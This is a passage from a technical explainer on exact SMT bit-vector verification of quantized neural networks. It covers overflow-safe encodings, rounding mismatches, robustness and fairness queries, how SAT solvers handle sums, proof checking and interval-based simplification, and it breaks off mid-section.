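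The same neuron can be written in other ways that have the same solutions. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses the layer formula of Giacobbe and colleagues for very small networks that help to prove properties of hardware designs. Negative numbers considerably slowed the solver, Bitwuzla, so the encoding sums the positive-weight and negative-weight products separately and then subtracts once. It also replaces each multiplication with shifts and additions. For the small neuron, this gives s = (2x₁ + x₁ + 4) − (4x₂ + x₂), where 2x₁ and 4x₂ are left shifts.

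### Accumulator width and overflow

The query uses 8 bits for s because the sum always lies between −71 and 49. For large networks, Giacobbe and colleagues give a sum of k products of B-bit numbers 2B + log₂ k bits, rounded up. Each product needs at most 2B bits. With B = 8, the largest product is (−128) · (−128) = 16,384, which is one too large for 15 bits but fits in 16. Adding k products can make the total k times as large, which takes about log₂ k more bits. A neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit values therefore needs 16 + 10 = 26 bits.

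With this width, the sum can't overflow, so the formula computes the same total as ordinary integer arithmetic. The rule can give more bits than necessary because it assumes worst-case weights instead of using the known ones. For the small neuron, it gives 9 bits when 8 are enough. Interval analysis, which computes bounds for every value in the network, can find narrower widths.

A formula that avoids overflow matches the device only if the device's own accumulator never overflows. The alternative is to give s the hardware's width, usually 32 bits. QF_BV addition and multiplication wrap around as the hardware does, so overflow needs no extra equations. Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2022) use fixed-width encodings of this kind for control software in *SMT-Based Model Checking of Industrial Simulink Models*. Exact formulas tend to be hard to solve, so the paper combines them with an encoding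 over mathematical numbers that is easier to solve.

A wrapped value can satisfy a property by accident. Suppose the small neuron had a signed 5-bit accumulator, which holds −16 to 15. At (8, 1), the sum of 23 would wrap to −9, and the clamp would set the output to 0 instead of the correct 5. The solver would still prove that the output is at most 5 for all nine inputs. The claim that the output is at least 1, which is true with an 8-bit accumulator, would fail on the four inputs whose sum exceeds 15.

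SMT-LIB 2.7 has standard operations that test for overflow directly, so a formula can rule it out. For example, bvsaddo is true if the signed sum of two m-bit numbers is at least 2^(m−1) or below −2^(m−1), and bvsmulo applies the same test to their product. Barrett (2025) announced these operations to the solver community in *bitvector overflow and conversion (to/from integers) operators*.

These tests must be part of the claim, not assumptions. To prove that nothing overflows, the query asserts that at least one test is true for some input, and an "unsat" result is the proof. If the query instead asserts that all the tests are false, the solver ignores every input that causes an overflow. With the 5-bit accumulator, 3x₁ is at least 18 and overflows on all nine inputs, so this assertion would exclude them all and the solver would again return "unsat" for any claim.

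Testing every operation is stricter than wrap-around hardware requires. At (6, 2), the product 18 overflows 5 bits, but the final sum, 12, fits and is correct. To test only the final sum, one can compute it in a wider vector and check that sign-extending its low five bits gives the same number. The stricter test is appropriate for C code because the C standard does not define the result of signed overflow, even in an intermediate step.

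### What "exact" means

As the previous section noted, Giacobbe and colleagues describe truncation towards zero but encode an arithmetic shift, which can give a different result for negative numbers. For a negative number, bvashr inverts all the bits, shifts right while filling with zeros, and inverts the bits again. Inverting −3 gives 2, shifting 2 right by one place gives 1, and inverting 1 gives −2. The shift therefore rounds −1.5 down to −2, whereas truncation towards zero would give −1.

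If the neuron then adds a bias of 2, it outputs 0, whereas truncation would give −1 + 2 = 1. *Neural Model Checking* copies both the description and the formula, so it has the same mismatch.

The two rules disagree only if the sum is negative and not a multiple of 2^F, and then the shift gives a result that is lower by 1. Even then, if the bias is zero or negative, t is at most 0 under either rule and the clamp returns 0, so only neurons with a positive bias can produce different outputs. The rule of Henzinger and colleagues adds the bias before the shift, so any negative total ends up as 0 and the difference disappears.

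A formula can express truncation just as easily with bvsdiv. This operation divides the absolute values of two signed numbers and then restores the sign, so −3 divided by 2 gives −1. Replacing the shift with bvsdiv by 2^F would make the formula match the description. Determining which of the two rules matches the networks behind the published results requires checking the tool's source code.

"Exact" or "bit-precise" verification is therefore exact relative to a particular set of arithmetic rules. The solver adds no approximation of its own, but it can't detect if those rules are wrong. For instance, Alsmann and colleagues define each fixed-point addition and multiplication as the exact result, rounded and then adjusted for overflow. They therefore round every product before summing, while Giacobbe and colleagues round only the finished sum, and a formula can be exact for either version.

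Before relying on a formula, one can test it against the device by fixing every input to a constant. The equations then determine every output, and the solver's values should match the device's bit for bit. A mismatch reveals an error in the encoding. Agreement on many inputs makes an error less likely, but rare cases such as ties may need inputs chosen to trigger them.

### Encoding local robustness

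In a local robustness query, the lower and upper limits for each pixel are constants, and the encoder should compute them in advance and clamp them to the range 0 to 255. If the formula computes them with 8-bit operations instead, a black pixel with value 0 and ε = 1 gets a lower limit of 0 − 1, which wraps to 255, and an upper limit of 1. No pixel value satisfies both limits, so the solver would report every image with such a pixel as robust, even if it isn't.

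Giacobbe and colleagues write the output condition as z_j ≤ z_c for every class j, where c is the expected class and z_j is the output for class j. The negation is that z_j > z_c for at least one j, so a classifier for the ten digits needs nine comparisons joined by "or".

The condition z_j ≤ z_c counts a tie as robust. Exact ties are rare over the real numbers but more likely with short integers. The 6-bit classifier has two fractional bits and a cap of 7, so under the paper's update rule each output is one of 29 integers, from 0 to 28. If c ties with another class for the largest value, the device may pick the other class. For a device that picks the first of the tied classes, the exact condition is z_j < z_c for classes listed before c and z_j ≤ z_c for those after it.

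The definition of c also varies. Giacobbe and colleagues define it as the class that the network assigns to the unperturbed image, although their reported counts are more consistent with c being the correct label. Henzinger and colleagues use the label that a human gave the image, so every misclassified image is its own counterexample.

Other distance measures are possible. For example, the formula can limit the total change over all pixels, instead of the largest single change, by comparing the sum of the absolute differences with a constant. Henzinger and colleagues note that such conditions may slow the solver down.

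### Encoding a property of two copies

Some properties compare two runs of a network, so the formula contains the network twice. Giacobbe and colleagues used such a formula to measure gender bias in a network that predicts students' mathematics scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained it on a public dataset of 1,000 students, with features such as parents' level of education and whether the student took a preparation course. The network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons.

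They call two students twins if all their features are the same except gender. The network meets the fairness condition for a bound β if the predicted scores of any two twins differ by at most β. To look for a violation, the formula describes twins s and t with predicted scores g and h:

(sᵢ = tᵢ for every feature i except gender) ∧ s_gender ≠ t_gender ∧ g = f(s) ∧ h = f(t) ∧ |g − h| > β

Each copy of f has its own variables for its neurons but uses the same weights. QF_BV has no absolute value, so the last condition becomes "g − h > β or h − g > β". Either inequality alone is enough, because swapping the twins turns one into the other. The subtraction needs enough bits to represent a negative result.

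To find the largest gap, Giacobbe and colleagues raised β until the formula became unsatisfiable. At that value the solver has proved that no twins differ by more than β, while the previous query had still produced a pair that did. They repeated this for five word lengths:

| Word length | Largest gap between twins, in points | Mean test error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 22 | 4.46 |
| 7 bits | 17 | 4.14 |
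| 8 bits | 16 | 4.37 |
| 9 bits | 15 | 4.38 |
| 10 bits | 15 | 4.59 |

The tightest bound fell from 22 points at 6 bits to 15 at 10 bits. (The paper's text gives the range as 15 to 21, which does not match its table.) But the mean error is slightly lower at 6 bits than at 10, so someone who chose the word length by test error alone would miss the larger bound at 6 bits.

The network probably learned most of the gap before it was quantized. The gap levels off at 15 points for the two longest word lengths, which suggests that it was about that size before rounding increased it. The training data may be the source, since male students scored 5.1 points higher on average. Measuring the gap in the real-valued network would show how much of it comes from quantization, but Giacobbe and colleagues do not report that figure.

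The gap is also a worst case over every combination of features the formula allows. The twins the solver finds may have a combination of features that no student in the dataset has, and typical twins may receive much closer predictions. A fairness audit could restrict the input condition to realistic combinations, but the proof would then cover only those.

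## How solvers decide the bit-vector formula

Most SMT solvers decide a bit-vector formula by translating it into a propositional formula, whose variables are only true or false, and passing that to a SAT solver. This translation is called bit-blasting. Preiner (2024), a developer of the solver Bitwuzla, lists Boolector, cvc5, Yices2 and Z3 among the other solvers that use it. Before translating, a solver simplifies the formula and may try to guess a satisfying assignment.

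### Simplifying and guessing

Word-level rewriting simplifies the formula while each variable is still a whole word. The small neuron from the previous sections shows how much this can achieve. The query asked whether the output y could exceed 5, where y is the shifted sum t clamped to the range from 0 to 15. The lower limit, 0, is not above 5 and the upper limit, 15, is, so a solver can replace the whole condition with t ≥ 6. Since t is s shifted right by two places, this is the same as s ≥ 24. The clamp and the shift are now gone, leaving

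3x₁ − 5x₂ + 4 ≥ 24

together with the limits on x₁ and x₂.

Rewrite rules must account for wrap-around. The solver can't reduce x + 4 ≥ 24 to x ≥ 20 by subtracting 4 from both sides, because in signed 8-bit arithmetic 127 + 4 gives −125, so x = 127 satisfies the second inequality but not the first. The clamp is also harder to remove in a larger network, where the next layer uses y in its own sums.

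Local search looks for a solution by starting from some assignment, computing the values the formula would need, and changing the inputs to match. In the version of the query that rounds to nearest, a counterexample requires s ≥ 22. If the search starts at (6, 1), then s is 17. Keeping x₂ = 1, it needs 3x₁ ≥ 23, so it raises x₁ to 8 and finds the counterexample. If the neuron rounds down, there is no counterexample, and local search would keep moving among the nine inputs without proving that none exists. Niemetz (2024), in *Tackling Scalability Issues in Bit Vector Reasoning*, reports that a search of this kind improves on bit-blasting for satisfiable formulas but can never establish "unsat". It could therefore help find adversarial attacks, but a robustness proof needs another method.

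### From words to clauses

Bit-blasting gives each bit of each word a true-or-false variable and replaces each operation with a circuit that computes it. A SAT solver takes the circuit as a set of clauses, each made of variables or negated variables joined by "or". A satisfying assignment makes every clause true.

The basic part of an addition circuit is the full adder, which adds three bits. Two of them, a and b, come from the numbers being added, and c is the carry from the position to the right. The result bit r is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The carry d, which goes to the next position, is 1 if at least two of them are. Fourteen clauses describe this exactly:

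```
Result bit r:
( a ∨  b ∨  c ∨ ¬r)   (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨  c ∨ ¬r)
(¬a ∨  b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬r)   ( a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬r)
(¬a ∨  b ∨  c ∨  r)   ( a ∨ ¬b ∨  c ∨  r)
( a ∨  b ∨ ¬c ∨  r)   (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨  r)

Carry d:
(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨  d)   (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨  d)   (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨  d)
( a ∨  b ∨ ¬d)   ( a ∨  c ∨ ¬d)   ( b ∨  c ∨ ¬d)
```

Each clause rules out one kind of wrong output. The first, for example, forbids r = 1 when all three inputs are 0. A chain of m full adders adds two m-bit numbers, and dropping the last carry makes the sum wrap around.

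Multiplying by a known weight takes only shifts and additions. The weight 13 is 1101 in binary, so 13x = 8x + 4x + x. For x = 11:

```
    1011    x
  101100    4x
 1011000    8x
--------
10001111    13x = 143
```

The shifts add no gates, and the number of additions is one less than the number of 1s in the weight, so 13 needs two. Negative weights can take many additions if the solver applies this method directly to their two's complement form. In 8 bits, −5 is 11111011, which has seven 1s and needs six additions. In 26 bits, it has twenty-five 1s and needs twenty-four. Multiplying by 5 and subtracting the result takes only one addition and one subtraction. This may be one reason negative numbers slowed down Bitwuzla in *Neural Model Checking*, whose encoding sums the positive and negative products separately.

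### How the SAT solver searches

Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver picks a variable, gives it a value and looks for clauses in which every entry but one is false. The remaining entry must be true, which fixes the value of another variable and may force more values in other clauses. This process, called unit propagation, ends when no more values are forced or when a clause becomes false, which is a conflict.

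Suppose a formula contains the full adder above and the clause (¬b ∨ ¬c), which forbids b and c from both being 1. The solver has already set d = 1 and now tries a = 0. The clauses (a ∨ b ∨ ¬d) and (a ∨ c ∨ ¬d) force b = 1 and c = 1, which violates (¬b ∨ ¬c). The solver traces the conflict back to its causes and learns the clause (a ∨ ¬d). It adds this clause to the formula, undoes the choices that led to the conflict and continues. From then on, whenever the solver sets the carry d to 1, it immediately sets a to 1 as well.

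The solver returns "sat" when every variable has a value and every clause is true, and "unsat" when it derives a conflict that does not depend on any of its choices.

### The size of one layer

The first layer of Giacobbe and colleagues' digit classifier connects 784 pixels to 64 neurons, which makes 50,176 products. A rough estimate of its circuit assumes 8-bit weights in which half of the seven bits after the sign are 1s:

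1. Each product adds 3.5 shifted copies of its pixel on average, so each neuron sums 2,744 copies, which takes 2,743 additions.
2. Each addition is 26 bits wide, the width that rules out overflow, so a neuron needs about 71,000 full adders.
3. The 64 neurons need about 4.6 million full adders, with 9 million variables and 64 million clauses.

The actual formula is smaller. A shifted pixel fills only 8 of the 26 bit positions, and the zeros in the others simplify the adders. Weights of zero need no circuit, and neurons that use the same multiple of a pixel can share the circuit that computes it. In a robustness query, each pixel can also take only a few values, which fixes many of its bits.

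The general multipliers in deployed networks add comparatively little to this layer. Multiplying a neuron's sum by a 31-bit constant in a 64-bit word takes about 930 full adders if half the constant's bits are 1s. That is just over 1% of what a first-layer neuron already needs, but the share is much larger for a neuron with only 32 inputs.

### Why long sums are hard

SAT solvers easily handle some formulas with millions of clauses, so the number of clauses is only part of the difficulty. Sums are difficult because clauses are poorly suited to expressing arithmetic.

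In simplified form, the small neuron's query requires 3x₁ − 5x₂ to be at least 20 when x₁ is at most 8 and x₂ is at least 1. Integer arithmetic rules this out immediately, since the largest possible value is 3·8 − 5·1 = 19. A SAT solver has variables only for the bits of 3x₁, so it has to express "3x₁ is at most 24" as several clauses about those bits. For a neuron with 784 inputs, it may need similar bounds on hundreds of partial sums.

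Unit propagation is also weak on sums. In a full adder, the result bit r follows only when a, b and c are all known. The lowest bit of a neuron's sum depends on the lowest bit of every pixel with an odd weight. If any of those pixel bits is not yet set, the sum's lowest bit could be 0 or 1. The solver may therefore have to fix many inputs before it reaches a conflict, and the clause it learns may include many of them. A long clause rules out very little, since one with 100 variables excludes only one of the 2^100 ways to set them.

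Clause learning relies on resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a third. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 objects don't fit into n boxes with at most one object in each, even though this follows from simple counting. Network queries also depend on adding up many small contributions, so they may be hard for a similar reason, but Haken's result doesn't prove that they need exponentially long proofs.

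Multiplication is hard for bit-blasting in general. *Bit-precise Reasoning via Int-Blasting* (Zohar, Irfan et al., 2022) reports poor scaling for 256-bit words, and even for 32-bit words when the formula multiplies or divides. In a network, however, one factor of each product is a known weight, so no single product is difficult. The formula is hard because each neuron adds hundreds of these products and all 64 neurons share the same pixels.

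### The balanced layout

Processors usually compute a neuron's sum by adding one product at a time to an accumulator. Translating this directly gives a chain. With eight products p₁ to p₈, the formula is

((((((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄) + p₅) + p₆) + p₇) + p₈

Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into halves, then split each half again, until only single products are left:

((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

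Both formulas contain seven additions, but in the second each product passes through at most three. For 784 products, both layouts take 783 additions. The first product in the chain passes through all 783, while each product in the balanced tree passes through at most 10, because ten levels of pairing can combine up to 2^10 = 1,024 terms.

Regrouping the additions does not change the result if they are exact or wrap around, but it can if they saturate or if the device rounds the running total after each step. Floating-point addition rounds after each step, so regrouping is not safe for a bit-precise encoding of a floating-point network.

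Overflow checks on intermediate totals also depend on the order of the additions. In signed 4-bit arithmetic, which holds −8 to 7, adding −5 + 2 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives running totals of −3, 1 and 5, all within range. The balanced layout computes 4 + 4 = 8, which overflows. With wrap-around the final result is still 5, but an intermediate overflow check would raise a false alarm. An encoding that checks each step, as verification of C code requires, must therefore keep the program's order.

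### What the 2020 experiment measured

Giacobbe and colleagues compared the two layouts on the 300 local robustness queries for their 890-neuron classifier, with ε of 1 or 2. Every query had a limit of 16 hours, on a 14-core Intel Xeon workstation with 64 GB of memory that ran 14 queries at once. These were the median times for Boolector:

| Word length | Chain | Balanced layout |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
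| 7 bits | Timeout | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 bits | Timeout | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 bits | Timeout | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 bits | Timeout | 8 h 58 min |

The balanced layout made Boolector about 11 times faster at 6 bits and made the longer word lengths feasible. Z3 and Yices2 timed out on the 6-bit network with both layouts, and CVC4 ran out of memory, so Giacobbe and colleagues didn't try these three solvers on longer words. CVC4's failure may be partly due to the set-up, because running 14 queries at once left each with less than 5 GB of main memory, although the machine also had 128 GB of swap space on disk.

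Even the queries that finish take a long time. At the 10-bit median, 300 queries would keep all 14 cores busy for about eight days, and the median doesn't reflect how long the hardest queries take. The paper states that Boolector with the balanced layout checked every instance, but it probably timed out on some of the 56 images that dropped out of the comparison with the real-valued network.

According to the paper, the runtime roughly doubled with each additional bit. That is about right on average, but the median rose almost fivefold from 6 to 7 bits and by only about half from 8 to 9. The number of nonzero weights may explain part of the jump from 6 to 7. The 6-bit network has two fractional bits, so weights are rounded to the nearest quarter. Every weight smaller than 1/8 in magnitude becomes zero, and the encoding omits its products. With three fractional bits, only weights smaller than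 1/16 round to zero. A longer word would then add products to the formula as well as widen each one. The paper doesn't report the number of zero weights, which is needed to separate the two effects.

Giacobbe and colleagues report the speed-up from balancing but don't explain it. One possible explanation is depth. In a chain, a change to the first product can affect 783 later totals, whereas in a tree the solver can learn facts about a small group of products and reuse them regardless of the values in the other groups.

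The width of the partial sums may also explain why the chain is slower than the tree. Most additions in the tree combine only a few products, so their totals are small. If each 8-bit partial sum had only as many bits as it needs, the average width would be about 18 bits in the tree and 25 in the chain, making the tree's circuit about a quarter smaller than the chain's. The encoding gives all of these sums the full width, so the solver would have to work out which bits are unused. Trimming the chain's widths in advance would test this explanation. If the chain were still much slower than the tree, width could not be the main cause.

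The method reached its limits on a larger digit classifier, a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56% test accuracy. At 6 bits, Boolector proved 99% of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 h 39 min. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out. Reluplex, the solver for real-valued networks, also failed on this network because of numerical instability.

### Solvers since 2020

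Bitwuzla succeeded Boolector, and much bit-vector work since then has tried to avoid fully translating operations that need large circuits. Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar (2024), in *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions*, added one such method to Bitwuzla. The solver first replaces the circuit for a multiplication x · y with a new variable p, constrained only by a few known facts about products. If this simpler formula is unsatisfiable, so is the original, because the simpler one allows every assignment the original does. If the solver finds an assignment, it checks whether p equals x · y. Suppose it proposes x = 3, y = 5 and p = 4. It could then add the rule that the product of two odd numbers is odd, which excludes this assignment and many other wrong ones, and search again.

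This method may not help much with the networks of Giacobbe and colleagues. It avoids large arithmetic circuits, which can cause trouble from about 32 bits, according to *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions*. The classifier's sums need at most 30 bits even at the longest word length, and its products have constant factors, which already keep their circuits small.

Translation to integer arithmetic, which Zohar and colleagues call int-blasting, looks more promising. It represents each bit-vector as one integer and writes wrap-around as a remainder, so an 8-bit a + b becomes a + b − 256k, where k is 0 or 1. If the sum can't overflow, k is always 0. With constant weights, a neuron's sum is then a linear equation. A right shift is linear too, because shifting s by two places gives the integer t for which s = 4t + r, with r between 0 and 3. Only the clamp requires the solver to consider separate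 cases. The solver can then get the bound in one step of arithmetic, where a SAT solver needs many clauses.

Integer translation also has weaknesses, mainly with operations on individual bits. Rappoport, Grumberg and Vizel (2026), in *Bit-Precise CHC Satisfiability Using Theory-Modular Reasoning*, tested a short program with a loop and a property that uses bitwise exclusive-or. Within two hours, the solver Spacer solved it for words of up to 9 bits with bit-vectors but only 3 bits with integers. Handling the arithmetic as integers and the exclusive-or as bit-vectors solved it immediately for words of up to 62 bits. This result doesn't count against using integers for a network, because a network has no such bitwise operations and no loop of unknown length.

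The annual solver competition, SMT-COMP, gives a broader measure of progress. Its *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) cover 10,703 formulas with a limit of 20 minutes each. Bitwuzla-MachBV, a modified version of Bitwuzla, came first with 10,523 solved. Bitwuzla itself solved 10,498, Yices2 solved 10,491, and cvc5, the successor of CVC4, solved 9,938. No entrant gave a wrong answer.

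These scores are a poor guide to performance on network queries. Bitwuzla solved about 94% of the competition's formulas within 24 seconds, but the median query of Giacobbe and colleagues took longer than the competition's time limit at every word length above 6 bits. Yices2 nearly matched Bitwuzla in 2025, but in 2020 it couldn't finish the 6-bit classifier in 16 hours. It is unknown whether today's version could, because there appears to be no published rerun of the 2020 queries on a newer solver. *Neural Model Checking* uses Bitwuzla on formulas of the same kind, but for very small networks. The best-documented improvements for the larger classifiers came from Henzinger and colleagues, who simplified the formula with interval analysis before solving it.

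A solver can also run one query on many processors. In SMT-COMP's 2025 contest for parallel solvers, which had only 46 bit-vector formulas, the winner, STP-Parti-Bitwuzla, solved 27 and ordinary Bitwuzla solved 21 (*Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Parallel Track*, 2025). Bitwuzllob, which combines Bitwuzla with the distributed SAT solver Mallob, won in 2026 on 64 cores, by a wide margin according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the research group behind Mallob. For a 300-image test like that of Giacobbe and colleagues, running separate images side by side already uses all the processors, so a parallel solver would mainly help with the few hardest images.

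### Checking an "unsat" answer

Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network on the reported input. An "unsat" answer comes with no input to test, so a bug in the solver could produce a false proof of robustness. To guard against this, a SAT solver can record every clause it learns for a much simpler program to check.

To check the learned clause (a ∨ ¬d) from the full adder, the checker assumes that it is false, so a = 0 and d = 1. Unit propagation then gives b = 1 and c = 1, which contradicts (¬b ∨ ¬c). The learned clause therefore follows from the earlier ones, and the checker may use it to test the next. The last clause is the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. If it passes, the original clauses are unsatisfiable. The checker makes no choices, so it needs none of the solver's complicated search code.

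A list of this kind covers only the SAT search. If an error in rewriting or bit-blasting had already changed the problem, the checker could confirm a correct answer to the wrong problem. *CVC5 at the SMT Competition 2022* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes proofs that start from the original formula and include the solver's preprocessing. cvc5 can check each step while building the proof, or export the proof for an external checker. One of its formats, LFSC, has a small checker that reads the permitted rules from a separate file, so a reviewer can inspect the rules without reading the solver's code. Even a complete proof covers only the formula, so it does not show that the device behaves as the formula describes.

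Checking a proof takes time. In the 2025 competition, bv_decide, a tool in the proof assistant Lean, solved 8,638 formulas, and a version called bv_decide-nokernel solved 8,862. The second version evidently skips the check by Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, so the check would have reduced the number of solved formulas by about 2.5%. Both versions were well behind Bitwuzla, so a user who insists on this kind of certificate loses more from the slower solver than from the check.

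Queries that run for hours produce long proofs, which are harder to check. In 2026 the SAtRes group presented PalRUP, a proof format that lets many processors write and check a proof in parallel. The group also entered that year's SAT competition with a version of Mallob that checks its proofs during the search. It performed much worse than the version without checks.

Giacobbe and colleagues report no proof checking for their robustness results. The closest example for neural networks is *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks whose neurons each have only two possible values. Its solver treats a whole neuron as a single constraint, and its checker handles the same constraints. Together they certified 99% of the yes-or-no queries in the paper's robustness benchmark, compared with 62% for the best earlier method,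 and ran nine times faster than earlier certified approaches. The design depends on two-valued neurons, so a network with 6-bit or 8-bit values would need a different constraint and new checking rules.

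## Simplifying the formula with interval analysis

A bit-vector formula doesn't state how large a neuron's sum can become, and a SAT solver needs many clauses to work it out. Computing bounds directly takes one pass through the network. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, compute these bounds before they build the formula and then leave out whatever the bounds show to be impossible. (The paper also proves the verification problem PSPACE-hard for output conditions in a certain bit-vector logic, which makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.)

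### Propagating intervals through a layer

Interval analysis computes a lower and an upper bound for every value, working from the inputs to the outputs. For the lower bound of a sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound. For the upper bound of the sum, it swaps these bounds. The shift and the clamp never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to both ends of an interval gives the interval of the output. QNNVerifier, a tool that checks a network's C code, uses similar intervals for the program's variables.

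The small neuron from the previous sections computes 3x₁ − 5x₂ + 4, shifts the sum right by two places and clamps it to the range 0 to 15. With x₁ between 6 and 8 and x₂ between 1 and 3, its bounds are:

| Value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sum s | 3·6 − 5·3 + 4 = 7 | 3·8 − 5·1 + 4 = 23 |
| Shifted sum t | ⌊7/4⌋ = 1 | ⌊23/4⌋ = 5 |
| Output y | 1 | 5 |

This proves without a solver that the output is at most 5. If the device rounds to nearest, the output interval is 2 to 6, which is too wide to settle the claim, and a solver then finds the counterexample (8, 1).

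The bounds of a single neuron are exact when its inputs vary independently, but in later layers they become too wide because intervals ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights and a bias of 8 instead of 4. Adding 4 before a two-place shift adds exactly 1 after it, so for these inputs the second output is always 1 higher than the first. Interval analysis puts the first output between 1 and 5 and the second between 2 and 6, so it bounds the second minus the first between 2 − 5 = −3 and 6 − 1 = 5.

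Intervals also widen as the permitted perturbation ε grows. The inputs in the table are exactly those within ε = 1 of the point (7, 2), where the sum is 15. Each unit of ε can move the sum by 3 + 5 = 8 in either direction, which gives 15 ± 8. At ε = 2, the sum can range from −1 to 31. In general, a first-layer sum can move by up to ε times the total magnitude of the neuron's weights, or by less if some inputs reach the end of their range first.

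More precise methods track some dependencies between values, but their bounds take longer to compute. Henzinger and colleagues chose plain intervals because the clamp's second bend makes linear approximations less effective, and its upper limit stops the intervals from growing indefinitely.

The encoder uses the intervals only to remove cases that no permitted input can reach, so the simplified formula has the same counterexamples as the original even though the intervals are overestimates. The simplified formula is valid only for the input region that produced the intervals, so the encoder has to build a new one for each image and each ε.

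### Removing clamp branches

A clamp has three possible results: 0, the cap C, or the shifted sum t itself. If t can never be negative, the lower test is unnecessary, and if t can never exceed C, so is the upper one. With bounds l and u on t, this gives six cases:

| Interval of t | Formula for the output |
|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ C | C |
| l ≥ 0 and u ≤ C | t |
| l < 0 < u ≤ C | max(0, t) |
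| 0 ≤ l < C < u | min(C, t) |
| l < 0 and u > C | the full clamp |

In the example, t lies between 1 and 5 and C is 15, so the output is t. If both inputs can take any value from 0 to 15, t lies between −18 and 12, so the encoder can still drop the upper test. When a neuron's output is constant, the next layer also becomes simpler, because the products of that output and the layer's weights are constants that the encoder can add to the biases.

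Both versions of the paper instead print the condition for the third case as u ≥ 0 and l ≤ C. Every interval not covered by the first two cases satisfies this condition, so the encoder would remove the clamp for all of them. At ε = 2, for example, t can be −1, and the formula would give an output of −1 instead of 0. The condition is probably a misprint, because it would prevent the last three cases from ever applying. Implementations should use l ≥ 0 and u ≤ C.

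### Using fewer bits

Giacobbe and colleagues gave every sum enough bits for the worst possible weights and inputs. Henzinger and colleagues write that width as 2k + log₂ n + 1 for n products of k-bit numbers, one bit more than the rule in the 2020 paper. For the small neuron, with two products of 4-bit numbers, it gives 10 bits. They replace it with a width that depends on the interval of the sum:

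1 + log₂(max(|l|, |u|) + 1), rounded up

The paper's formula leaves out the rounding, but a word must have a whole number of bits. For a sum between 7 and 23, the formula gives 1 + log₂ 24 ≈ 5.6, which rounds up to 6. Six bits are enough because a signed 6-bit number ranges from −32 to 31.

With rounding to nearest, the query for the small neuron shrinks to a 6-bit sum without a clamp. The bias is now 6, because half the divisor has joined the original 4:

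```
(declare-const s (_ BitVec 6))
(assert (= s (bvadd (bvmul #b000011 ((_ zero_extend 2) x1))
                    (bvmul #b111011 ((_ zero_extend 2) x2))
                    #b000110)))
(assert (bvslt #b000101 (bvashr s #b000010)))
```

These lines replace everything in the earlier query except the declarations of x₁ and x₂ and the conditions on them. The conditions must stay because the shorter formula is correct only for inputs that meet them.

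### Reusing products

An input x feeds every neuron in the next layer, so the formula multiplies it by many weights. Some of these products are the same or nearly the same. For example, if one neuron uses 3x and another uses 6x, the encoder can compute 3x once and shift it left by one place to get 6x.

Henzinger and colleagues put the probability that two random 8-bit weights are equal at about 0.4%, assuming that all values are equally likely. But 64 outgoing weights form 2,016 pairs, so on average about eight pairs match. With 6-bit weights, about 32 pairs match.

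The encoder sorts an input's outgoing weights by magnitude and takes them one at a time. The appendix of the technical report lists five rules for avoiding a new multiplication:

| Weight w | Product to use |
|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0 |
| w = 1 | x |
| w equals an earlier weight v | v·x |
| w = −v for an earlier weight v | −(v·x) |
| w = v·2^k for an earlier weight v | v·x shifted left by k places |

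If no rule applies, the encoder adds an ordinary multiplication and can reuse the result for later weights. For 6-bit weights, the rules leave at most 24 multiplications per input, however many neurons the input feeds. The rules miss some possible reuse. For example, the encoder can't use a product with 3 to get the product with −6, because no rule combines a shift with a change of sign.

### The 2021 experiment

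Henzinger and colleagues tested local robustness on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small pictures of clothing. The classifiers had 6-bit weights, and their training took the rounding into account. The baseline was the earlier encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues, with its balanced sums. Both encodings ran on Boolector, which passes its clauses to a separate SAT solver. The baseline ran once with Lingeling and once with the newer CaDiCaL, and the simplified encoding ran only with CaDiCaL.

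| Dataset and ε | Images checked | Solved: earlier encoding, Lingeling | Solved: earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | Solved: simplified encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| MNIST, 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| MNIST, 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| MNIST, 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 87 | 2 | 44 | 76 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
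| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

With the same SAT solver, the simplified encoding solved 318 of the 391 MNIST queries, compared with 115 for the earlier one. Most of the gain is at ε = 2 and above, where the earlier encoding rarely finishes. The simplified encoding also solves a smaller share of queries as ε grows, as expected when wider intervals leave more clamps in the formula.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, reran the simplified encoding on the same MNIST network with a limit of two hours per query. Their counts closely match those in the 2021 paper, with the same number of images solved at ε = 1 and one fewer at each larger ε. However, the two papers describe the network differently. The 2021 paper lists layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons and 52,650 parameters, which is the correct total for those layers. Zhang and colleagues list only one hidden layer, giving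 the network as 784-64-10.

They also trained networks of their own at 6 bits and ran the simplified encoding on them:

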